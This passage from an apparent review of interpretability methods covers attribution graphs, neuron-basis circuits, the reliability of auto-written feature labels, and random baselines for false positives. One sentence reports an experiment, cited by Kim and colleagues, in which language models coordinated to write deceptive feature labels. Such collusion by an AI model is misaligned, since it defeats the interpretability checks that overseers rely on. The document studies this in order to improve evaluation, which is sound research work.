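Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried attribution graphs on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had analyzed this task by hand in 2023 and found that certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. The task suits a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) because much of the computation happens in MLP layers.

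The Goodfire researchers trained a CLT with 589,824 features and built a graph for this one prompt. They selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs, then varied the starting year to see which answers each feature promoted. Many responded to larger numbers and promoted later years, so the method found relevant parts without the specially designed experiments used in the hand analysis.

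But the features had different roles from the neurons. The top feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after a starting year of 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers, which works against the task. Others promoted even numbers or multiples of five.

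It is unclear how many of these differences are errors. GPT-2 small may use some of the extra patterns, and features that work against the right answer can belong to a circuit, as the negative name movers do. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might remove irrelevant features. The test examined only hand-picked features and did not intervene on them, so it does not measure precision or recall. The test supports the claim that a graph can identify the right kind of computation, but not that the graph breaks that computation down correctly.

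### Detecting wrong reasoning steps

Graphs may contain useful information even if some of their details are wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced each of the model's MLP layers with a transcoder and had it solve problems step by step. For each step, they built an attribution graph and summarised it in numbers, such as how many features were active and how influence was spread among them. A separate classifier then used these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong.

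The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong steps from correct ones, where chance is 0.5. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems. The last column shows the best score among ten methods that use only the model's output probabilities or raw activations.

| Tested on | Trained on the same task | Trained on another task | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.55 or 0.70 | 0.76 |
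| True/false logic | 0.76 | 0.46 or 0.62 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.44 or 0.57 | 0.63 |

The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods miss. But the signs of an error differ between tasks, and a classifier trained on one task often did little better than chance on another. To catch 95% of wrong steps, the classifier also had to flag 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K.

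Attribution graphs look different when the model makes a mistake, but this is only indirect evidence that they are faithful. Graphs could consistently misrepresent the mechanism and still show this difference. The layout of the connections also mattered least for detecting mistakes. Without it, the AUROC for arithmetic fell from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the statistics on activations and influence lowered it to 0.88.

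Zhao and colleagues also used a graph to correct an error. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 correctly, then multiplied by 7 too early. The graph showed a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected a second error by strengthening a feature. These examples show that a graph can help locate a feature that affects the answer. But Zhao and colleagues analyzed the model with transcoders in place, so the corrections are weaker evidence about the original Llama than the Sacramento experiment is about Haiku.

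### Using the model's own neurons

Many of these problems arise because the graph describes a substitute for the MLP layers. Researchers could avoid them by building graphs from the model's own neurons, which need no error terms. Researchers have mostly used trained features instead because single neurons often seemed to have several unrelated functions.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that this was largely a misreading. He helped find one of the best-known examples of superposition, in which an image model appeared to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination back out, so the model was not using it to store the car feature. He also argues that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letter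 sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains that sequence.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had classified only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The new figures depend on how much weight the auditor gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis.

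Experiments on circuits give the idea some independent support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits of about 200 neurons, roughly as small as circuits of SAE features, reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. Earlier comparisons had used MLP outputs, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

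The same paper repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama and found small groups of neurons that represent the state. Changing these neurons changed the capital that the model named. Although Llama is a different model from Haiku, this result makes it less likely that the intermediate step is an artifact of the transcoders.

There is also evidence that neurons reproduce a model's behavior better than transcoders do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), whose subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise", compared transcoders with sparse versions of the MLP layers that keep the original neurons. The transcoders' reconstruction error was between those of two neuron-based versions, but replacing the MLP layers with transcoders changed the model's output substantially more than replacing them with any of the neuron-based versions.

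Ameisen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons in tests of the copy and its graphs. The difference in method may explain part of the disagreement. Ameisen and colleagues made the neurons sparse by setting every activation below a threshold to zero, whereas the Llama experiments replaced neurons outside the circuit with their average values. Zero ablation can make a circuit look much worse than mean ablation does.

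Neuron graphs would remove the transcoder's errors but not the other problems. The Llama method also holds attention patterns fixed when it ranks neurons, so it does not explain why a head attends where it does. It still uses linear approximations to estimate how neurons affect one another, although their responses are nonlinear. Even if most neurons do have one main function, someone still has to identify it correctly.

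## How accurate are the labels that language models write for features?

A circuit made of neurons or features explains little until someone works out what each one responds to, and researchers leave most of this work to language models. One model, the explainer, reads text that activates a feature and writes a short label. Another, the scorer, uses the label to predict the feature's activity on other text. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score, but a high-scoring label can still be misleading.

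### How auto-labelling works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to write and score labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. Given Cammarata's recent audits, some of the low scores may reflect GPT-4's limits as an explainer.

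In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a similar pipeline for SAE features. They ran each target model on 10 million tokens and recorded where its features were active. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and wrote a label. Its labels scored about as well as those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human.

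### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Most papers use one or more of these scores:

- For simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.
- For detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and predicts which ones activate the feature.
- For fuzzing, the scorer reads excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In some excerpts the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature, and in others they are on different tokens.

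Bills and colleagues used simulation to score labels. Paulo and colleagues introduced two other methods, detection and fuzzing. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $600 to $700 by either of these methods, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation.

The same label can score well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a feature responds to "of" only in legal documents, and its label is "the word 'of'". The label does well on fuzzing, because the scorer can easily check whether the marks are on "of". It does badly on detection, because most English text contains "of" and the scorer will predict that the feature is active nearly everywhere.

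Another feature illustrates how a detection score works. It responds to agreements of any kind, but most strongly to contracts, and the explainer has labelled it "legal contracts".

| Excerpts | Number | Scorer predicts "active" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly active (contracts) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weakly active (promises, handshakes) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Inactive (random text) | 10 | 1 | 9 |

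The scorer is right on 16 of 20 excerpts, so the detection score is 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The label's recall is 7/10, or 70%, and its precision is 7/8, or 88%. Some papers instead report AUROC, which also accounts for the scorer's confidence.

Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The scores are informative but often differ from human judgement.

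### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

The label "legal contracts" is too narrow, and the test detects this only because it includes weakly active excerpts. If all ten active excerpts were contracts, the scorer would get all ten right and the score would rise to 95%.

Paulo and colleagues tested labels for more than 500 features across the full range of activity. Labels based on only the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive text but missed more of the weakly active text. Labels based on a wider sample covered more of that text, but some were too vague to be useful. If a pipeline uses the strongest examples both to write a label and to test it, the test will not reveal the weakly active text that the label misses.

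### Text that fits the label but does not activate the feature

A feature can also be narrower than its label. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions watermelons, and a "watermelon" feature is active on only half of those texts. A detection test with 50 random inactive texts would almost never include one that mentions watermelons, so the label could score close to 100% and still be wrong about half of the texts that mention them.

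Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such features. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method does not use labels, so a bad label cannot cause a low sensitivity score. In early trials, they also gave the model the feature's automated label, but this made its texts less likely to activate the feature. They think this was because some labels were too general.

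In the test on a dictionary of one million features for Gemma 2 2B, 82 (6%) of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Eight had zero sensitivity, although three of these may be artefacts, because the new texts began with the relevant words and gave the feature no earlier context.

A blinded check with human raters supports the method. The raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

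Low sensitivity therefore seems uncommon among features with high-scoring labels, at least among those that Tian and colleagues could test. They excluded rare features and many that need a longer context. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 for those with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million.

### Random text and near misses

Random inactive text makes detection easy, because most of it has nothing to do with the label. Suppose the ten inactive excerpts in the contracts example were about lawsuits and wills instead, and the scorer wrongly predicted that five of them would activate the feature. The score would fall from 80% to 60%, even though neither the label nor the feature had changed.

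*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured how much label scores depend on the inactive text used to test them. It tested labels for 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight models, first with random inactive text and then with near misses, on which the feature was inactive but a similar one was active. For Gemma 2 9B, AUROC fell from 0.833 to 0.675 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them. Across all eight models, and with Qwen and Mistral in either role, AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83 with random text and between 0.64 and 0.71 with near misses.

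Near misses reveal labels that are too broad, but a low score may also result from a feature that activates inconsistently. If a "watermelon" feature fails to activate on a text about watermelons, the scorer will get that text wrong even though the label describes the feature's other examples well.

Labels in a circuit can also be less accurate than a random sample of features suggests. Delisle and Tan separately tested the 100 features in each model whose removal did the most damage. In GPT-2, with random inactive text, the labels for these features scored 0.470, slightly worse than chance, when Qwen wrote them and Mistral scored them, and 0.665 when the roles were reversed. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the labels for the most important features scored slightly better than those for random ones.

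### One label for many features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, notes that detection scores also miss cases where one label is equally true of many features. McCann examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, including "plural nouns" for 101 features, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other.

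Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. The label supplies an average of 6.65 bits, which leaves 2.85 bits, or as much uncertainty as a choice between about seven features.

Detection cannot reveal this overlap because it tests each feature separately. If "plural nouns" predicts the activity of 101 features, it can score well on all of them. In a circuit, features with the same label may do different jobs. According to notes in the same dataset, some "plural nouns" features respond mainly to scientific text, while others predict words such as "are" and "were".

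McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares each feature with its closest neighbours. The scorer is given one text that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and uses the label to pick the text that activates the feature. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5.

It is unclear how common this problem is among machine-written labels. Many of the 722 features concern singular and plural words, so some repetition is natural. McCann expects machines to repeat labels at least as much as people do, but did not test this. Machine-written labels are often longer, which makes exact repetition less likely, but two labels can be worded differently and still mean the same thing.

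### What activates a feature and what it does

All of these scores measure how well a label describes the text that activates a feature. In a circuit, the feature's effect on later parts of the model matters too, and the activating text can fail to reveal it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The label "full stops" would be correct in either case.

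In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. First, they checked whether each neuron was active on all the text that referred to the labelled concept and on no other text. Then they changed the neuron's activity to see whether this affected how the model used the concept. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concepts. The second result does not prove that every label was wrong, because other neurons may serve the same function.

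Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Its ordinary label, which describes that text, had a detection score of only 0.6.

To score descriptions of effects, they strengthened a feature while the target model wrote text, then measured how much more probability the scorer assigned to the description given that text than given normal output. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a low fuzzing score can mean that the explainer described what activates the feature instead of what the feature does. An attribution graph needs both kinds of description, because each feature responds to some signals and sends others.

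### Can the scores be trusted?

A scorer might also do well without using the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The site had cropped most active excerpts so that the most active token was in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached 97.9% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive excerpts. The language models that had scored the labels reached 83.8%.

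Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on inactive excerpts were in random positions instead, the rule would score 88.0%, and its advantage would no longer be statistically clear. However, another rule, which used only the number of marks and not their positions, scored 96.9%.

There is little sign that the language models used the position shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also ran a simulation test on text without this shortcut. One scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' real activity, and this fell to 0.013 when Chen gave the features each other's labels. The labels therefore contain real information, even though the Neuronpedia scores are weak evidence of it.

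Repeating a test can also change which labels look best. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested about 250 features in each of two models, varying one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, with 1 meaning perfect reliability.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
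|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of active text | about 0 | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.16 to 0.35 |
| Explainer | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.24 to 0.27 |

Detection scores were the most reliable overall, but when van der Ben and colleagues drew a new sample, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the original ten little more than expected by chance. Rewording a label without changing its meaning changed its fuzzing score a lot. Reliability can also be low because the features are about equally easy to describe, which leaves few stable differences to measure. Averages over many features were much steadier, so they are safer to use than the score of a single feature in a circuit.

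### Bad labels or bad features?

A label may score low because the explainer missed a pattern or because the feature has no clear pattern. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interactive system to help people tell these cases apart. They tested it on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had labels from Llama, GPT and Gemini models, and each label had three scores.

Three experts each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories. They sorted some by hand, and a classifier used those judgements to sort the rest. The table shows the totals for each expert.

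| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy: the examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Labels miss a surface pattern, such as part of a word | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels miss the context, such as topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

An example of an arbitrary split is a feature for words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state", which has its own feature. Each label may look fine until someone compares the two features.

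In all three sets of results, noisy features were at least five times as common as features whose labels missed a pattern. If this is right, better explainers would fix only a small part of the problem, and researchers would need better dictionaries. But the exact totals are unreliable, because each expert assigned only 85 to 106 features to a final category by hand and left the rest, more than 99% of the 16,384, to the classifier. For one category, two of the experts gave the classifier only two training examples.

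Kim and colleagues checked the classifier's results on 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. One of the researchers assigned the reference categories with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They scored accuracy against these categories with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each category equal weight (1 is perfect). The experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. These features were harder than average, so the classifier may do better on the whole dictionary.

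The judgements made by hand show a smaller difference in the same direction. The experts called 16, 20 and 25 features noisy, and found missed patterns in 5, 9 and 6. These samples are not random either, because the system chose many of the features for their difficulty. Some "noisy" features may also have clear effects on the output that the experts could not see from the activating text, as the reputation feature does.

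### Models that write and grade the labels

Kim and colleagues worry that language models both write the labels and judge them, with little human checking. Often the same model does both. For example, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to write feature descriptions and then test them. In *DECODE*, Llama wrote one of the three labels for each feature and scored all three.

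This is less circular than asking a model whether it likes its own label, because the correct answers come from the target model's activations. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that yes-or-no predictions leave less room for a model to favour its own work. But an explainer and a scorer can still make the same mistakes, and both may interpret a vague label in a way that a human reader would not. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels.

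Their results suggest that scores alone are a poor substitute for human review. Sorting the 233 features by score thresholds alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.36. It recognised only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained. The three experts' combined results reached 0.62, which supports the use of human judgement. The comparison doesn't show whether those judgements can be extended automatically, because every feature in it had at least one judgement made by hand.

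### Better labels and better tests

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies and rank the kinds of evidence for a feature's label. They consider a few selected examples weak evidence. They consider correct predictions of whether new text activates the feature, which an ordinary detection score measures, moderate evidence. Near misses, counterexamples and tests that distinguish the feature from similar ones provide stronger evidence.

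Explainers can use counterexamples to improve a label as well as to test it. In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 suggested text that might contradict its label, then revised the label based on the neuron's activity on that text. This raised the scores. The method should help most with labels that are too broad, because it looks for counterexamples rarely found in random text where the neuron is inactive.

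Using several explainers gives a reviewer more ideas to check. *DECODE* groups similar phrases from its three labels to show where the explainers agree. But the explainers may all make the same mistake. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that labels could remain very similar while their scores changed substantially. Agreement can also influence the reviewer. One of Kim and colleagues' experts read the shared phrases before the examples and later had to reverse three decisions, while the two who looked at the examples first did not have this problem.

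Researchers can also test features without labels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, propose intruder detection, in which a person or model has to find the one text in a group that does not activate the feature. This avoids errors from the model that writes labels, but an analyst still needs labels to describe a circuit.

Researchers who use labels can follow Chen's advice and report how well the scorer does with shuffled labels and how well simple rules do without any label. These comparisons show whether the label contributes to the score, but not whether the feature reflects anything the target model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite tests in which features from untrained, random networks got similar label scores.

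## How often do the methods find structure that is not there?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested many small regions of the salmon's brain separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise give about 50 false positives.

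Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research has a problem with "dead salmon", their term for cases where an analysis returns an explanation of a system that contains no relevant mechanism. A neural network with random weights is an obvious test case because it has learned nothing. They cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other methods gave plausible explanations of random networks. In some toy models, researchers found many incompatible explanations for the same network.

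### Random networks as a comparison

To test for false positives, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance threshold. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these results.

Correction does not help with their second result. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. Random layers scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a probe can still learn that words like "awful" tend to appear in negative reviews. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment that the network did not compute.

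Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

If the trained network beats all 100 random copies, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Beating all 20 of a smaller set is enough to get p below 0.05.

They tried this with three kinds of probe. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The gap grew in later layers, so a larger test might find a significant difference. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

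The third probe predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input, already explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. This fell to about 38% after random layers, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Comparing trained and random layers can therefore separate what a network has learned to compute from what was already in its input.

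### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model with random weights of the same average size and spread, either with or without its original token embeddings
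- the model as it was before training began
- a control version of the trained model, which received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

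The control suggests that random models score well because a word normally enters the model as the same vector every time. Random layers turn that vector into a signal that an SAE can detect. The SAE can then learn a feature for the word, and a language model can easily label that feature. Heap and colleagues found features in random models for words such as "small", "tasks" and "trainers".

The label scores did not capture one difference between the trained and random models' features. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In random models, most features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broader features also had high-scoring labels. One would expect this if later layers represent more abstract concepts.

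Heap and colleagues cite two other comparisons that found clearer differences between trained and random models. In one, label scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones. In the other, SAEs found far more meaningful structure in a chess-playing model after training than before.

### SAEs with random parts

An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the target model alone and restricted one of these parts to random values. They built three versions:

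- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, each feature responds to a random pattern. The SAE learns only the directions and how strong the pattern must be to activate the feature.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

Korznikov and colleagues report that their random baselines nearly matched ordinary SAEs in the main tests, which used the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Labels for the baselines' features had an accuracy of 0.87 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for the SAEs. Scores for predicting a concept from a single feature were 0.69 for the baselines and 0.72 for the SAEs. Scores for changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, such as which country Paris is in but not which language its people speak, were 0.73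 for the baselines and 0.72 for the SAEs.

These near-matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is only partly random. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so a direction can easily have a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and 0.6 to something learned from the data (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The encoder also learns freely in this version, and label scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines.

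The fully frozen versions did worse on most measures. In one comparison, an ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variation in the activations and the soft-frozen version explained 79%, but the version with a frozen decoder explained only 58% and the one with a frozen encoder only 60%. Both scored about 0.6 on fact editing. The frozen encoder gives the stricter test of labels. Only about 30% of its features had labels that scored above 0.7, but that is still a lot for features whose response patterns are random.

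Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Each data point combined about 20 of them. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation, but one recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Each SAE also learned 3,200 features, so if each recovered feature had one match, over 90% of the features learned by the three weaker designs matched no true feature.

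This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a false positive rate for features, but it may not apply to language models, because the artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike real concepts. Recovery also depended heavily on the design of the SAE. When all the features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered three out of 3,200.

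### Are the trained features empty?

If trained and random models get the same label score, a high score does not show whether a feature is something the model learned or a by-product of the text. But neither set of experiments shows that features from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more in trained models than in random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

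The two baselines also test different things, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. A random target model shows whether a score depends on what the model learned, and a partly random SAE shows whether it depends on what the dictionary learned. Researchers who report label scores should ideally report both baselines, since a score of 0.90 is much less impressive against a baseline of 0.87 than against one of 0.50.

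The fact-editing results suggest that intervention experiments need baselines too. In that test, software learned which features to swap between two subjects. It had tens of thousands of features to choose from, so it partly succeeded even when the features were random directions. Researchers who pick a few features in advance, as in the Sacramento experiment, are much less likely to succeed by accident.

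### Circuits compared with random circuits

A random network is an awkward comparison for a circuit because it cannot do the task. GPT-2 small with random weights would not reliably score "Mary" above "John". Its clean and corrupted scores would be nearly equal, so the faithfulness formula would divide by a number close to zero.

Shi and colleagues instead compared published circuits with random circuits in the same trained model. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until it had enough edges. A published circuit passed if they could conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it was more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. They used 100 random circuits, so a published circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass.

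The circuits found by hand did well. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

Shi and colleagues then checked whether removing a published circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. In one version, they drew the random circuits only from edges outside the published circuit. In a harder version, they drew them from the whole model, so a random circuit could include some of the published edges. The table shows these results and those of three stricter tests.

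| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Removal, compared with edges outside the circuit | Removal, compared with edges from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass | not reported | not reported |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
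| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear | pass | fail |

Equivalence means that the circuit does the task as well as the full model, in which case each should score higher than the other on about half of the inputs. The IOI circuit scored higher than GPT-2 small on 24% of inputs, and the other three hand-found circuits scored higher than their models on 3% to 10%. Independence is the strict removal test described earlier, which checks whether the rest of the model still contains information relevant to the task.

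Minimality means that a circuit has no unnecessary edges, so it bears most directly on false positives. To find out how much an unnecessary edge matters, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change in the score. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times, then looked for edges in the original circuit whose removal changed the score no more than removing the random ones did. The Docstring circuit passes this test in their main results, but in their appendix fewer than half of its edges mattered more than the random ones.

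About half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, could be removed without making either circuit less faithful. Some of the removed edges may be backups that the model does use, so it would be wrong to read these figures as false positive rates. People also found both circuits by hand, and automated methods could do better or worse.

Beating random circuits is a much easier test. The method in the earlier example returns all 100 correct edges along with 319 wrong ones. A random circuit of the same size would contain only one or two of the correct edges on average, so the method's circuit would almost certainly beat it.

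### When almost nothing is relevant

Searching for features makes false positives worse because there are so many candidates. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 features, of which 100 matter for some behaviour. A test detects 90% of the features that matter and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. It returns 90 true findings and 999 false ones, so about 8% of its findings are right. For half of them to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

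A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. If a test with the same error rates checks all 1,089 findings, it keeps 81 of the true ones and about ten of the false ones, so 89% of the remaining findings are true. But two tests that use the same ablation or prompts may make the same errors, and then the second removes far fewer false findings.

Another option is to require stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues used in their minimality test, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 100,000 features, a threshold of 5% becomes 0.00005%. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it can miss many real features with modest effects. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict because it allows some false findings.

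### Estimating the error rate with fake features

Enkhbayar (2025) applied this approach to SAE features in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, using a statistical method called knockoffs. It gives each real feature a fake copy, or knockoff. The software generates the copies to imitate the real features' correlations with one another, without using the answers (in this study, whether film reviews were positive or negative). A copy therefore gives a classifier no information about the answer beyond what the real features contain. The method has four steps.

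1. Record the activity of the real features on each text and generate the copies.
2. Train a classifier to predict the answer from the real and fake features together.
3. For each pair, subtract the size of the copy's weight in the classifier from the size of the real feature's weight. Call the difference W.
4. Keep the features whose W is at least some threshold t.

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore a rough estimate of how many irrelevant features have W at or above t. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method uses the smallest t for which

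(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features at one layer of Pythia-70M, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features reached it. At most 11 features could have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the fraction above 0.1.

The 10% limit holds only if the copies are realistic, which requires knowing how the features' activity is distributed. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with matching averages and correlations. Enkhbayar writes in the introduction that the method does not assume normality, but this step does. SAE features are usually zero on most text and never negative, so a bell curve is a poor match for many of them. A classifier might then treat an irrelevant feature differently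 from its copy, and the estimate of false findings could be too low. One check would be to shuffle the positive and negative labels and rerun the method many times. It should then rarely select anything.

Even if the assumption holds, the 10% is an average over many repetitions, so it does not support Enkhbayar's suggestion that researchers can report that at most 10% of these 129 features are false positives.

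The paper also describes the 75% of features that the method rejected as being noise or spurious correlations, but their rejection does not show that they are. Some may have had effects too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences, and others may have duplicated a feature that the classifier was already using. Features unrelated to sentiment may still represent something else.

The method's biggest limitation for circuit discovery is that it tests whether features are associated with human labels, without using Pythia's output. A selected feature might therefore track sentiment without affecting anything the model does. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association does not establish causal importance. A version for circuits would need fake edges that behave like irrelevant real ones. Shi and colleagues' minimality test uses random paths for a similar purpose, but it does not control the false discovery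 rate.

### Why there is no general error rate

Nobody has established a general false positive rate for circuit discovery. The comparisons with reference circuits described earlier give figures only for particular cases, and those figures vary widely with the algorithm, the cutoff, the target model and the quality of the reference circuit.

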